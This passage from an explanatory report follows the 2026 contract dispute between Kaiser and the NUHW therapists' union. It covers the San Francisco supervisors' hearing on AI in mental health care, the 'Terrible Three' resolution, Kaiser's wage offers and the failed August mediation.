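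The hearing took place on 21 July, the day after the union filed its e-visit complaint, and Kaiser's executives did not attend. In a letter to the board five days before the hearing, quoted by Becker's Behavioral Health, Kaiser had denied that AI was making clinical decisions, taking over clinicians' jobs or treating patients in their place. Board president Rafael Mandelman took Kaiser's absence as a sign that the therapists' account was "pretty accurate". This inference is weak, because a company has good reasons not to debate its proposals during contract talks in front of politicians who sympathise with the other side. But Kaiser's absence meant that the supervisors heard little about why it wanted the changes.

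NUHW's *San Francisco supervisors show support for Kaiser therapists at special hearing* (2026) summarises the testimony. Lui said patients felt they were being given a take-it-or-leave-it choice, and that some had waited a long time to find a therapist with her background. Molly Parsons, another Kaiser therapist, praised Kaiser's integrated system and asked why it would want to separate mental health care from the rest. She said Kaiser "clearly" wanted to shrink its mental health workforce radically. The contract proposals would make such cuts easier, but Kaiser's recent hiring in Northern California is evidence against her claim.

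Linda Michaels, a psychologist and co-founder of the Psychotherapy Action Network, argued that replacing therapists would save money in the short term but cost more later. This could happen if patients who get too little treatment at first end up in hospital. Because Kaiser is both insurer and provider, it would have to pay for that hospital care, which gives it some reason to treat patients adequately from the start. However, some of those patients will have switched to another insurer by then.

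Some critics accepted a role for AI in mental health care. One speaker told the supervisors that it could help with administrative tasks and assist clinicians, according to NUHW. In August, the union publicised a Democratic Party resolution that backed using AI to "support and augment" mental health care.

#### The "Terrible Three"

On 1 September, the supervisors unanimously passed a resolution asking Kaiser to withdraw what the union called its "Terrible Three" demands. According to NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026), the demands would give Kaiser full control over AI, let it lay off workers as it sent more patients to outside providers, and let it change its model of care at its sole discretion. The resolution puts some public pressure on Kaiser but does not bind it.

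The list differs from the one that dominated the talks the previous autumn, when two of Kaiser's "Big 3" proposals were about scheduling: the ratio of new to returning patients, and patient care time. The union now put AI first, split the model of care into two demands, and moved the scheduling issues into a general sentence about protections won in the 2022 strike. Kaiser had not dropped the scheduling issues, and in August it was still offering an "updated definition" of patient care time. The union had changed how it presented the dispute, and many outlets followed it. Local News Matters, for example, headlined its report on the resolution as a call to limit AI.

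Some coverage also made it unclear what Kaiser had admitted. Becker's Behavioral Health reported that Kaiser "said" it was using AI to record therapy sessions and screen patients. That sentence should probably not count as an admission that the e-visit uses AI. It closely resembles one in the union's press release, which refers to AI for recording and "algorithms" for screening, and it fits poorly with Kaiser's own statement about the e-visit later in the article.

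### Mediation without a deal

By June, Kaiser had agreed to the mediation that, according to the union, it had declined earlier in the year. On 1 July, Kaiser accused the union of "stalling" because the union was not available until August (Sims and Smith, 2026, *An update on contract negotiations*). The sides eventually agreed to meet from 11 to 14 August.

Kaiser went into mediation offering the same 17.5 percent in raises it had proposed in February. Therapists would get 5 percent on ratification, 4.5 percent in October 2026 and 4 percent in each of the next two Octobers, which compounds to 18.7 percent. They would get no back pay for the time since the old contract expired. The October 2026 raise depended on therapists ratifying the contract by then, and it is unclear whether they would get it later if they missed that date.

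Sims and Smith (2026), in *NUHW bargaining next steps*, estimated that a full-time therapist with a master's degree and seven years' experience could have earned up to $5,900 more since October 2025 if the union had accepted Kaiser's earlier offers. That is about $130 a week. A therapist would lose more pay in a three-day strike than in a month without these raises, but the loss from the missing raises continues until there is a contract. Kaiser could reduce that loss by offering back pay, as it in effect did with a lump sum in 2022.

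Mediation brought no progress, according to NUHW. By 1 September, members had authorised a three-day strike, but the union had not set a date. The labour charge over the triage changes, which had provided the legal basis for the March strike, also appeared unresolved. In its July complaint, NUHW said it had filed the charge with the National Labor Relations Board but mentioned no ruling. On 2 September 2026, nearly a year after the old contract expired, KALW reported that Kaiser and the union had not yet scheduled their next negotiation.
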